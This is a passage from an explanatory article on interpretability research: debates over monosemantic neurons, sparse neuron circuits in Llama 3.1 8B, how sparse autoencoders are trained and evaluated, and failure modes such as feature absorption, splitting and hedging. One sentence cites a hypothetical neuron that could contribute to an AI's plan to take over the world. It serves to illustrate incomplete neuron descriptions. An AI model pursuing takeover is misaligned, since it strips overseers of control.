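Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture".

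In the "iy" neuron example, "diy" shares letters with "iy" and a meaning with "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing in common. With enough links, one could connect almost any two concepts this way. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to the essay, imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and gives Italian origin as their common property. The example is meant to show that a seemingly random list may have a pattern, but it shows equally well how easily an inventive reader can find one afterwards.

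The essay answers this kind of objection by counting meanings differently. It recommends grouping the meanings of a neuron that has two or three, because the network treats those meanings as similar. It calls monosemanticity, the property of having a single meaning, "almost the wrong question", and suggests asking instead what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out. But if sharing a neuron is itself the evidence that the network treats two meanings as similar, no neuron could count against the theory. Testing the theory requires a measure of similarity that does not depend on the neuron, or a description that predicts when the neuron will fire on new inputs.

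By that standard, "V shape" is a good description because it leads to risky predictions, such as that a pool table should activate the neuron and a dobermann should not. The Base64 example is better still, since anyone can decode the addresses and check for "pr" words without stretching the definition. "Do it yourself" is weaker because someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would not have predicted it and would have to add it to the description separately.

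Nanda also worries that descriptions of neurons may be incomplete. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A description can be right about nearly everything a neuron does and still miss the combination that matters. HeadTopics reports a related objection, that understanding a model requires explaining how its neurons connect into circuits. Cammarata expects the connections to help, because each neuron understood limits the possible explanations of its neighbours. An audit of single neurons does not address whether this works, because that depends on the circuits.

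### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how many MLP neurons a model needs for a particular behaviour. The paper uses "circuit" to mean a small part of a model's computation that accounts for such a behaviour. Researchers often build circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders because they expect circuits of neurons to be too large.

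Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and a noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", should not affect its choice. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select a circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs.

They measured the model's preference m as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the other form. To test a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average value and computed

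faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the preference of the intact model and m(∅) is the preference when all units of the chosen kind are at their averages. If m(M) is 5, m(∅) is 1 and m(C) is 4.8, for instance, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's own units to their averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same ratio should then fall to about zero.

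Two changes made the neuron circuits much smaller than in earlier comparisons. The first was to treat the values before W₂ as the neurons, whereas earlier studies had used the entries of the MLP block's output, after W₂. With this change, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many units. Their explanation is that only the values before W₂ have preferred axes.

The second change was in how to choose the neurons. Testing each neuron separately would be slow, so researchers estimate its effect by multiplying the change in its value between the singular and the plural sentence by the sensitivity of m to that neuron. The usual method averages the sensitivity over several points between the two sentences. Arora and colleagues computed it in a single pass, treating the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for each sentence. They used this simplification only to rank the neurons,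 and tested the circuits on the original model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, making these circuits as sparse as those built from the latents of autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two tokens as two units. Neurons are also more practical than latents because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The autoencoder circuits could include that error as a separate unit.

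Arora and colleagues ran a second experiment on a version of the model trained to follow instructions, using questions that require two steps, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their values changed the answer.

These results weaken the argument that neurons are useless as units of analysis. They are less informative about superposition, because a neuron in the agreement circuit may also take part in many unrelated behaviours that the test sentences did not elicit. Circuits can be small even when they share neurons in this way. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy network, each feature used only a few of the shared neurons.

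### From MLP neurons to the residual stream

Researchers train many sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, but the favorable results for neurons do not hold for its axes. The outputs of an MLP block go straight into the residual stream and use the same axes. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many units when they used these axes instead of neurons.

Neurons with one main meaning would imply a crowded residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, but its residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions. When a neuron fires, the MLP block adds that neuron's column of W₂, a fixed direction, to the residual stream. Cammarata estimates that about 70% of the neurons have one main meaning, which is 4,480 neurons in an average layer. At most 1,600 of their directions can be perpendicular to one another. If each of these neurons registers a different feature,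 a single layer writes almost three times as many features into the residual stream as it has dimensions, and all the layers write into the same space.

The calculation has two weak points. First, many neurons may have nearly the same meaning, in which case there are fewer features than neurons. Second, later layers may read only some of what a layer writes, and overlapping directions count as superposition only if a decoder can recover the features. But even if the essay's main claim is correct and single neurons rarely combine unrelated concepts, there could still be a reason to train autoencoders on the residual stream. The case for training them on the MLP activations before W₂ is weaker, because the neurons themselves are a serious alternative there.

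## How does a sparse autoencoder find features, and what has it found?

A sparse autoencoder is given only activations, so training must find the feature directions and the feature values together, whereas the decoders in the theory of superposition start from known directions. The method relies on features being sparse. If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, a dictionary that contains those directions can reconstruct each activation with a few latents. A dictionary of other directions would need more latents or leave a larger error.

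### The training loop

Two papers of 2023 set the pattern for later work on language models. One was *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. The other was by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In its basic form, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and store the activation h of each token at one chosen layer.
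2. Encode each activation as a long list of latents, z = ReLU(E(h − b) + e). Each row of the matrix E is the direction along which one latent reads, and e holds one offset per latent.
3. Decode the latents into an approximation of the activation, ĥ = b + Dz.
4. Compute the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the latents, and λ sets its weight.
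5. Change E, e, D and b slightly so that the loss falls, and repeat with new activations.

Training could lower the penalty without making z sparser, by halving every latent and doubling the length of every column of D. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of the columns. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues instead multiplied each latent in the penalty by the length of its column.

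The features an autoencoder can find depend on which layer it is trained on. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected abstract features. The residual stream is also smaller than the MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they wanted one with many features that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

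### One activation through a tiny autoencoder

The French word "triste" from the first example has the activation (2, 1). Suppose training has produced three latents, whose columns in D are (1, 0) for negative emotion, (0, 1) for French and (0.6, −0.8) for "mentions a dog". If the encoder uses the same directions and b is zero, the three readings are 2, 1 and 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. The 0.4 is interference, since the word has nothing to do with dogs.

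| Encoder | Latents z | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, offsets of 0 | (2, 1, 0.4) | (2.24, 0.68) | 0.16 |
| ReLU, offsets of −0.5 | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| TopK with k = 2 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.5 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The second row shows the main defect of the L1 penalty. The negative offsets set the dog latent to zero, but they also shrink the two correct latents. With λ = 1, the loss in this row is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The correct latents (2, 1, 0) would give a higher loss, 0 + 3 = 3, so training moves away from the correct values. If the active directions are perpendicular, the loss is lowest when each active latent is λ/2 below its correct value.

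Gao and colleagues looked for the same shrinkage in real autoencoders. They kept the set of active latents fixed and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. These were on average larger than the encoder's values in autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, but not in those trained with TopK.

TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty because k fixes the number of active latents, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs activations better than the L1 method at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grows with the size of the dictionary. However, TopK keeps k latents for every token, even when fewer would be enough. Suppose a mildly sad English word has the activation (0.8, 0). The readings are 0.8, 0 and 0.48, so TopK with k = 2 keeps the false dog reading. BatchTopK instead fixes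 the total number of active latents across many tokens, so the number can vary from token to token.

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ, which training adjusts. A reading above θ passes through unchanged, and any other reading becomes zero. With θ = 0.5, the false reading of 0.48 disappears. The loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their size:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero latents)

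The penalty is now the same whether a latent's activation is 0.6 or 2, so shrinking the activation doesn't reduce the penalty. But the number of active latents changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so training has to approximate the effect of a small change in the threshold.

A threshold doesn't help if the interference is strong enough. For the activation (2, 0), the dog latent has a value of 1.2. A better encoder would use a different direction from the decoder. For example, the direction (0, −1.25) gives 0 for negative emotion and still gives 1 for the dog direction. Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions for the encoder and decoder, partly to save memory. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, started with the same directions for both and then let training change them separately.

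Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, puts the latents in order and requires a good reconstruction from the first group alone, from a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the whole list. Suppose the first group has a latent for negative emotion and a later group has one for anger. The negative-emotion latent has to fire on angry text too, because the anger latent is not available for the smallest reconstruction. In ordinary training, the anger latent can fire on that text in place of the negative-emotion latent, a failure called absorption. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives reduced absorption as the benefit of this method.

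The choice of sparsity can matter as much as the variant. In an experiment reviewed by Lamsiyah and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50, and nobody knows the right k for a language model's activations.

The best reconstruction is not necessarily the best result. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct each activation perfectly with just one latent, by having a separate direction for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the activations' structure.

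### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model. According to Templeton and colleagues, it recovered latents with a single meaning, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, but researchers doubted that the method would work on large models. The table lists the main feature extractions since then, along with the one by Cunningham and colleagues.

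| Source | Model and place | Number of latents | Active per token | Some reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly the residual stream | Twice the number of dimensions in the main comparison | Depends on the penalty | Better descriptions than for other directions, except in late layers |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream, middle layer | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | Fewer than 300 on average | At least 65% of variance explained |
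| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, residual stream, five sixths of the way through | 16 million | Fixed by k | Predictions as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Five Gemma 3 models, every layer, three places in each | About 16,000 to 1 million | Targets from 10 to 150 | No latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens |
| Qwen Team, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, residual stream, every layer | About 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | Almost no latents that never fire |

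The last two rows are public releases. The Gemma 3 models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Google also trained autoencoders for the instruction-following versions. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) mostly covers base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for the instruction-following versions of Qwen3.

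The results in the last column measure different things, and none directly measures whether the latents match the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues used the description scores that OpenAI had devised for neurons. Latents scored higher than individual axes, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. For the first five latents in one dictionary, the correlation between the values predicted from the description and the actual values ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57. The best of these descriptions accounts for only about a third of its latent's variance.

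Scores like these should be compared with a baseline. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values during training. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The share of variance explained has a different weakness. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few positions of the activation and often at only a few tokens, such as the first in a text. They can make nearly all the variance lie along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the unexplained share of variance into two parts:

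U = w U₁ + (1 − w) U₂

Here w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, U₁ is the unexplained share along that direction, and U₂ is the unexplained share everywhere else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs that direction almost perfectly but leaves 33% of the remaining variance unexplained therefore still explains 99.96% of the total variance.

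Delisle and Tan found that in Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the total unexplained share. Rescaling the activations reduces this difference in some other releases. The Qwen Team removed activations of extreme length before training, and found them most often at the first token. Headline figures from different releases are therefore comparable only if researchers treat these activations in the same way.

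A third test replaces h with its reconstruction ĥ and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Many researchers express the result relative to a model in which h is set to zero. By this measure, the GPT-4 autoencoder preserves 98.2% of the model's performance. But setting h to zero is so damaging that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate the computing power needed to train a model from scratch to the same prediction loss. For the same autoencoder, this is 10% of what GPT-4 needed.

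### Latents and neurons

If single neurons have one main meaning, as Cammarata argues, a latent might just copy a neuron from an earlier layer. Templeton and colleagues checked this in the smallest of their three dictionaries. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the latent above 0.3.

They also computed description scores for 100 random latents and 100 random MLP neurons, using Claude 3 Opus as the describing model, and the latents scored clearly higher. This favours latents over neurons as units to interpret, but the newer audits of GPT-2 XL suggest that a describing model from 2024 may have missed much of the pattern in the neurons.

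### Single tokens, tokens in context and meanings

Some latents look like entries in a lexicon. Cunningham and colleagues found latents that fire only on full stops, on the word "the" or on line breaks, and one described as firing on words beginning with "w". A person could write each of these as a rule that a program could apply without a language model.

Another latent, number 556, fires mostly on apostrophes, though not on all of them, and more weakly on some other punctuation. Removing it mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". A second latent fires on the apostrophe in "I'll" and "they'll", and a third on the apostrophe in "don't" and "wouldn't". A lexicon that looks up one token at a time cannot distinguish these uses.

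Claude 3 Sonnet has many such contextual latents. One fires on "be" in "want to be" and its variants. Others fire on a given position in a list, whether the items are numbers, letters or first names. These do not fire on the first line, probably because nothing yet shows that a series of lists has begun. A phrase lexicon could include "want to be", but a list position has no characteristic words to include.

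Other latents respond to what a passage is about, whatever words it uses. The latents for countries often fire where a text describes a country without naming it. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was the most active one on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text.

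A latent for errors in code has a less obvious boundary. It fires on division by zero and on the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The latent also affects the model's output in the way its description suggests. When Templeton and colleagues set it to a high value, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Sonnet gave the output that faulty code would have had without the fault.

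Some of these abstract latents represent negative emotions. Given the text `John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels`, Sonnet predicts a word such as "sad". Two latents contributed most to that prediction. One, for wanting to be alone, is active from the word "alone" onwards. The other, for sadness and grief, is active on "John feels". Neither "John" nor "feels" is a sad word, so a lexicon would probably not count either as sadness.

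Such latents carry over to some languages better than others. The Qwen Team searched separately in 13 languages for latents that fire more often on toxic texts than on harmless ones. For each language, they used 4,000 texts to find the latents and 1,000 others for testing. They classified a text as toxic if any of a few chosen latents fired anywhere in it. In English, this rule had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of more than 0.90. Latents chosen on English texts also worked well for Russian and French but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The languages shared the most latents in the middle layers, and European languages shared more with one another than with distant languages.

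These latents also sometimes fire on text that their names don't describe. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 firings for each of four latents. Strong firings nearly always fitted the description, but weak ones fitted it less well. The latent for transport infrastructure fires on trains, tunnels and even wormholes, but also weakly on mechanical instructions about through-holes. The four latents were chosen because they were easy to interpret, and the ratings measure precision, not recall. Gao and colleagues judged that a large fraction of their latents' random firings, especially for GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

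### Concepts that are too rare

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. They gave the model a prompt about each borough, took the five most active latents on the last token, had Sonnet describe them, and asked a person whether any description singled out the borough.

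To find out why, they repeated the search with chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 names in each group. They also counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Common names nearly always had a latent, and rare ones almost never did. A name had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that ever fire. The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries.

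| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Latents that fire, N | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | Once in 11.7 million tokens |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but represents concepts only about 11 times as rare. If the rule continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. If training also needs a fixed number of examples per concept, the training data has to grow in proportion.

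The result has two limits. First, the autoencoder's training data closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a concept's rarity in the autoencoder's data from the effect of its rarity in Sonnet's. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work that recovers more of the rare concepts by choosing the autoencoder's training texts differently, which suggests that rarity in the autoencoder's data matters at least in part. Second, outsiders cannot easily repeat the test on Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope, because the training data are private. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the public dataset FineWeb-Edu, where anyone can count how often a concept appears.

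Second, an autoencoder can represent a concept without having a latent dedicated to it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City. Someone searching only for a New York City latent would conclude that the city was absent. By contrast, a lexicon's makers can add an entry for a borough that people rarely mention, but the entry will miss texts that refer to the borough in other words.

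### Latents that never fire

A latent that is never active contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error doesn't change it. Researchers call such latents dead. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in a dictionary could end up dead.

Two changes reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their GPT-4 autoencoder. They initialized the encoder with the decoder's directions, so that each latent starts out reading along the same direction it writes. They also added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others, so that training can revive them. The Qwen Team used the same term.

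Both Gao and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it does not fire in 10 million tokens. A latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would nearly always be counted as dead, even if it worked perfectly. Some of the 65% of latents counted as dead in the largest Sonnet dictionary could be of this kind, although Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number, and the later results support that expectation.

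### The part no latent explains

Larger dictionaries rebuild activations more accurately, but the improvement may have a limit. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 autoencoders. One term shrinks as latents are added, and another depends only on k, the number of latents active per token. According to the formula, about 20% of the variance remains unexplained when k is 32, and about 18% when k is 128, however large the dictionary becomes. These limits are extrapolations, but they imply that missing latents are not the only source of error.

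Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error h − ĥ in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. If a dictionary lacked latents for some features, their directions would be missing from ĥ, and a linear map from h could predict part of the error. They fitted such a map using 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary.

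Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that can't be linearly predicted "nonlinear error". In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same, while the linearly predictable part shrank. They infer that the features still to be learned are mostly in the linear part, and that larger dictionaries may never remove the nonlinear error.

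They tested this by training new autoencoders on the two parts of one dictionary's error. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. Descriptions of the first autoencoder's latents were also about five percentage points more accurate. Both differences fit the explanation, but they are small. Both parts of the error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

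The width theorems give a reason to suspect that a weak encoder causes the nonlinear part of the unexplained variance, because sparse optimisation can recover features that a single linear map and a ReLU cannot. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Predicting the nonlinear part from the autoencoders of earlier parts of the model worked better, accounting for between 4% and 14% of it. In some layers outside the middle, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but Google had released too few dictionaries for those layers to establish the trend.

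## How closely do the recovered features match a property with a known definition?

If a latent seems to represent "starts with S", researchers can count its mistakes, because a program can list every word that starts with S. A lexicon made from that list would have perfect precision and recall. Researchers can't say exactly how often a sadness latent is wrong, because people can disagree about whether a text is sad.

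This property is somewhat useful to a language model, and it isn't trivial to compute. The model receives "short" as a single token, without its letters, so it can only learn the spelling from its training text.

### The first-letter experiment

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma-2-2B, which is good at naming the first letter of a token. They used all the residual-stream autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google's set of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Each prompt contained a few examples, such as `tartan has the first letter: T`, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to name. They took the activations from the new word's token.

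They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the others. Picking the single latent that best predicted the letter gave nearly identical results, so a poor choice of latents is unlikely to explain the scores.

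No autoencoder matched the probes. The letter latents had high precision and low recall when few latents were active per token, and the reverse when many were. The average F1 score was highest at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model's layers and at 50 to 100 in the second half. The best number varied between letters, and rare ones such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries. The comparison favours the probes, because their training used labels for this property, but it shows that the activations contain information that the chosen latents miss.

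Latent 6510 in one layer-3 dictionary has an F1 score of 0.81 for "starts with S" and fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly, and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on that token instead, and responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Chanin and colleagues tested which latent the model's answer depended on by setting latents to zero one at a time. They measured the change in the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. They then removed only the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the probe's direction, and zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" latent also supplied the information that the word starts with S.

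This is called absorption, and it is easy to overlook because latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

### Why training favours a latent with exceptions

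Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" has the direction (0, 1). The token "snake" has the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). One dictionary could have a separate latent for each direction. Another could keep the first latent but combine both directions in the second, with the column (1/√2, 1/√2).

| Token | Separate latents | L1 penalty | Absorbing latents | L1 penalty |
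|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, √2) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly, but the absorbing one has the smaller penalty and therefore the lower loss. An encoder can easily produce its latent values. It computes the general latent as the dot product of the input with (1, −1), which gives 1 for "snake" and, because of the −1, 0 for "short". It computes the other latent as the dot product with (0, √2).

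Other ways of enforcing sparsity also favour absorption. The absorbing dictionary needs one active latent for "short" instead of two, which lowers a penalty on the number of active latents. Under TopK with k = 1, only the absorbing dictionary reconstructs "short" without error.

In a real model, a word may affect the activation much more than its first letter does. If the activation for "short" is (1, 8), the sparsity penalty is 9 with separate latents and √65, or about 8.06, with a merged one. Merging therefore reduces the penalty by 0.94, which is almost all of the general latent's share, although the merged direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with "starts with S".

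Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues proved that each step in moving the general feature into the specific latent lowers the penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof covers one family of solutions and does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features.

Experiments with known features support the argument. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only if another did, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever both were present. Since the features' directions do not overlap, a hierarchy of features and a reward for sparsity are enough to cause this failure without superposition or interference.

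Absorption can also be partial. In one experiment, the general feature's strength varied slightly, and its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were present at full strength. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the latent did not fire. In another experiment, the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present. The measured recall of such a latent depends on the threshold for counting it as firing.

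A lexicon with a fixed hierarchy, such as LIWC's anger and negative emotion categories, cannot develop exceptions of this kind.

### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues used a four-step procedure:

1. Find the latents that together represent a letter. Starting with the best one, add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
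2. Collect the tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each such token, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the correct answer.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the top latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

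Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report average rates as high as about 0.35, which means the letter latents detect at most 65% of the tokens that the probe detects.

The true rate could be higher or lower. Chanin and colleagues consider their figures conservative because the procedure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. Shi and colleagues note that the researchers set the thresholds by hand, that there is no estimate of false positives, and that the tests on language models cover only spelling. The procedure stops working around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to the end of the prompt.

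The cases a latent misses matter for control as well as detection. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a different letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and setting another letter's latent to its usual value. In the best dictionaries this worked well on average, but it changed the answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because zeroing the true letter's latent has no effect on a token where another latent encodes that letter.

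### Splitting and hedging

In a layer-0 dictionary, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a small "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which several more specific latents replace a general one. It does little harm here because one can pool the two latents to detect tokens that start with either form of the letter. Pooling them raises the F1 score by about 0.08, while further latents add less than 0.01 each. With absorption, pooling is impractical because one would need to find a separate latent for each exception, such as "short".

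A feature can split into several latents even when the data contain no finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a yes-or-no property spread over at least ten latents, each of which fired on a small, mostly separate set of prompts with no obvious theme.

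Large dictionaries encourage absorption, but a dictionary with too few latents mixes related features in a single latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this problem hedging.

Suppose negative emotion has the direction (1, 0) and anger (0, 1), so an angry text has the activation (1, 1). Suppose also that 20% of texts are negative but not angry, 5% are angry, and the autoencoder has only one latent. A latent with direction (1, 0) reconstructs the non-angry negative texts perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on each angry text, which averages to 0.05 over all texts. Tilting the direction to (0.97, 0.23) adds an error of about 0.05 on each non-angry negative text but reduces the error on each angry text to about 0.55. The average falls to 0.038, and minimising it gives a latent with about a quarter as much anger as negative emotion. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso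 found this ratio when they trained a one-latent autoencoder on features with the same frequencies.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here, because the tilted latent fires on the same texts as before. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other.

| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
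|---|---|---|---|
| **What happens** | Specific latents replace a general one | A specific latent fires in place of a general one | One latent mixes related features |
| **What training gains** | Sparsity | Sparsity | Lower reconstruction error |
| **Where it is worst** | Large, sparse dictionaries | Large, sparse dictionaries | Small dictionaries |
| **Main symptom** | Each latent covers only part of the concept | The general latent has unpredictable exceptions | The latent's value also depends on a second feature |

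Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to an existing dictionary and continuing to train it. If a new latent represents a feature that an old latent had partly contained, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. They compared these shifts with shifts along random directions and with shifts in a copy of the dictionary that received the same extra training but no new latents. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still detectable at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

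They also traced one case in which a new latent responded to links to style sheets, the files that control a web page's appearance. The old latent that shifted most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links, and had apparently contained part of the more specific feature.

A mixed latent could still describe the language model correctly, even though it matches neither of the properties that people would define. Shi and colleagues note that the model itself may merge related features, as the toy networks did when they had room for only one of two directions.

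### Chess positions and grammar

Board games provide many more properties with known values. Shi and colleagues review work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on language models trained on game records. In chess, the moves determine the whole position, so researchers can check whether any latent indicates, for example, which piece is on a given square. The first score in the table measures how well single latents classify such properties. The second measures how well the properties can be predicted using several latents for each, selected for at least 95% precision in training, where the property is predicted if any of them fires.

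| What researchers tested | Single latents | Several latents |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries for an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, for comparison | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries recover something the model learned. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the difference between them suggests that a property is often split across latents, each covering only some of the positions where the property holds. Even when combined, the latents do worse than the probes.

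High scores can also be misleading. At the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, the combined latents still scored 0.52. When the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. The high score came from pieces that had not moved, and predicting those correctly is little evidence that the model tracks the game.

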